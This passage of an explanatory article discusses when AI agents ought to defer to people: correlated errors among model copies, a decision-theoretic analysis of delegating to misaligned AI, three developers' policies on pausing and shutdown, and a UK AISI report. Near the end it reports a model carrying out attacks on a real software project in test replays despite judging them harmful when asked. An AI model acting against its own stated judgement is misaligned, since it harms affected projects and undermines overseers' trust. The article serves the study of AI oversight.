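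The figures also hold only if the mistakes are independent. Five copies of one model may well misjudge the same things. In the extreme case where they always make the same mistakes, the harmful action goes ahead 10% of the time under every rule in the table. A second opinion from a different model or a person is then more useful than four more from copies of the first.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that agents that can't consult each other should each hold back more than they would on their own judgement alone. An agent that thinks an action is worthwhile should consider why none of the others has taken it.

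### When to let an AI decide

An AI system may have better information than the person it works for but slightly different goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice to delegate as a decision under uncertainty that depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and what options it has that the person lacks.

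In one of their examples, Alice can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8 dollars, each equally likely. If she always opens it, she makes $2 on average. Before deciding, Bob would learn one amount that isn't in the box. If he shared Alice's goals, letting him decide would raise her average to about $2.33. But Bob also gets a private bonus of $4 or cost of $3 for opening the box, with equal probability, so he sometimes makes the wrong choice for Alice, and her average falls to about $1.92. Bob's better information is worth 33 cents to her, but his different goals cost her 42 cents, so she should decide for herself.

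Delegation can be worthwhile when the delegate has more options. In another example, Alice has three boxes and Bob has the same three plus two better ones. They reason identically, but Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.9. She would gain from delegating even if Bob kept 1 for himself each time. Extra options can also make delegation worse if they include ways to do more damage.

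Herrmann and colleagues then ask when a person should be willing to delegate *every* decision. Even if the AI shares the person's values, the person must trust its expectations completely, so that on learning the AI expects at least a certain result, the person always expects at least that result too. If their values may differ, the person must also agree with the AI's preferences after learning what it believes and wants. Few people could reasonably trust any AI this much.

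An AI can be worth trusting with one kind of decision even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose it forecasts a 60% chance of rain whenever rain is certain, and a 40% chance whenever rain is impossible. For someone who has no idea whether it will rain, letting the AI decide on a simple bet about rain is never worse than deciding alone, and is often better.

The theory assumes that the person and the AI both maximise expected value, which people and language models don't do reliably. It also requires an estimate of how far the AI's goals differ from the person's. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning this difference by trial and error, but point out that this method becomes less practical as the stakes rise. An operator can compare a routing program with human dispatchers over a thousand ordinary trips, but nobody should run that experiment on decisions about whether to drive through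 a flood.

### What developers ask of AI agents

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that stopping for human input during a long task can waste a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while continuing with other work, or making choices that people can easily reverse. But it wants Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the time. Anthropic allows Claude to object to an instruction to stop, but not to resist or evade it.

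OpenAI relies more on agreement in advance. Under the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, an agent should work within an agreed scope that sets which side effects are acceptable, when it must pause for approval, and when it must stop unless someone extends the time limit. It should also keep its actions reversible where it can, for instance by backing up a file before editing it.

Microsoft's draft code gives human control the most weight, ranking it above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, judging by THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

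All three companies want people to be able to stop their models, but they handle the drawbacks of stopping differently. Anthropic lets the model weigh much of this itself, which is flexible but depends on the model's judgement. OpenAI uses a scope to settle more of it beforehand, which works well only if the user foresees what might go wrong. Microsoft accepts more failed tasks in return for a rule that is easier to check.

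Stopping partway through a task can also do harm. If an agent deletes old medical records and then halts before saving the new ones, the hospital is worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. So an agent should ask before starting an irreversible step, and developers should divide long tasks into parts that a person can safely interrupt.

Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 often judged an attack on a real software project harmful when asked separately, but still carried out such attacks in replays of the test. Using a separate program to block irreversible actions until a person approves them is therefore safer than relying on the model to stop itself.
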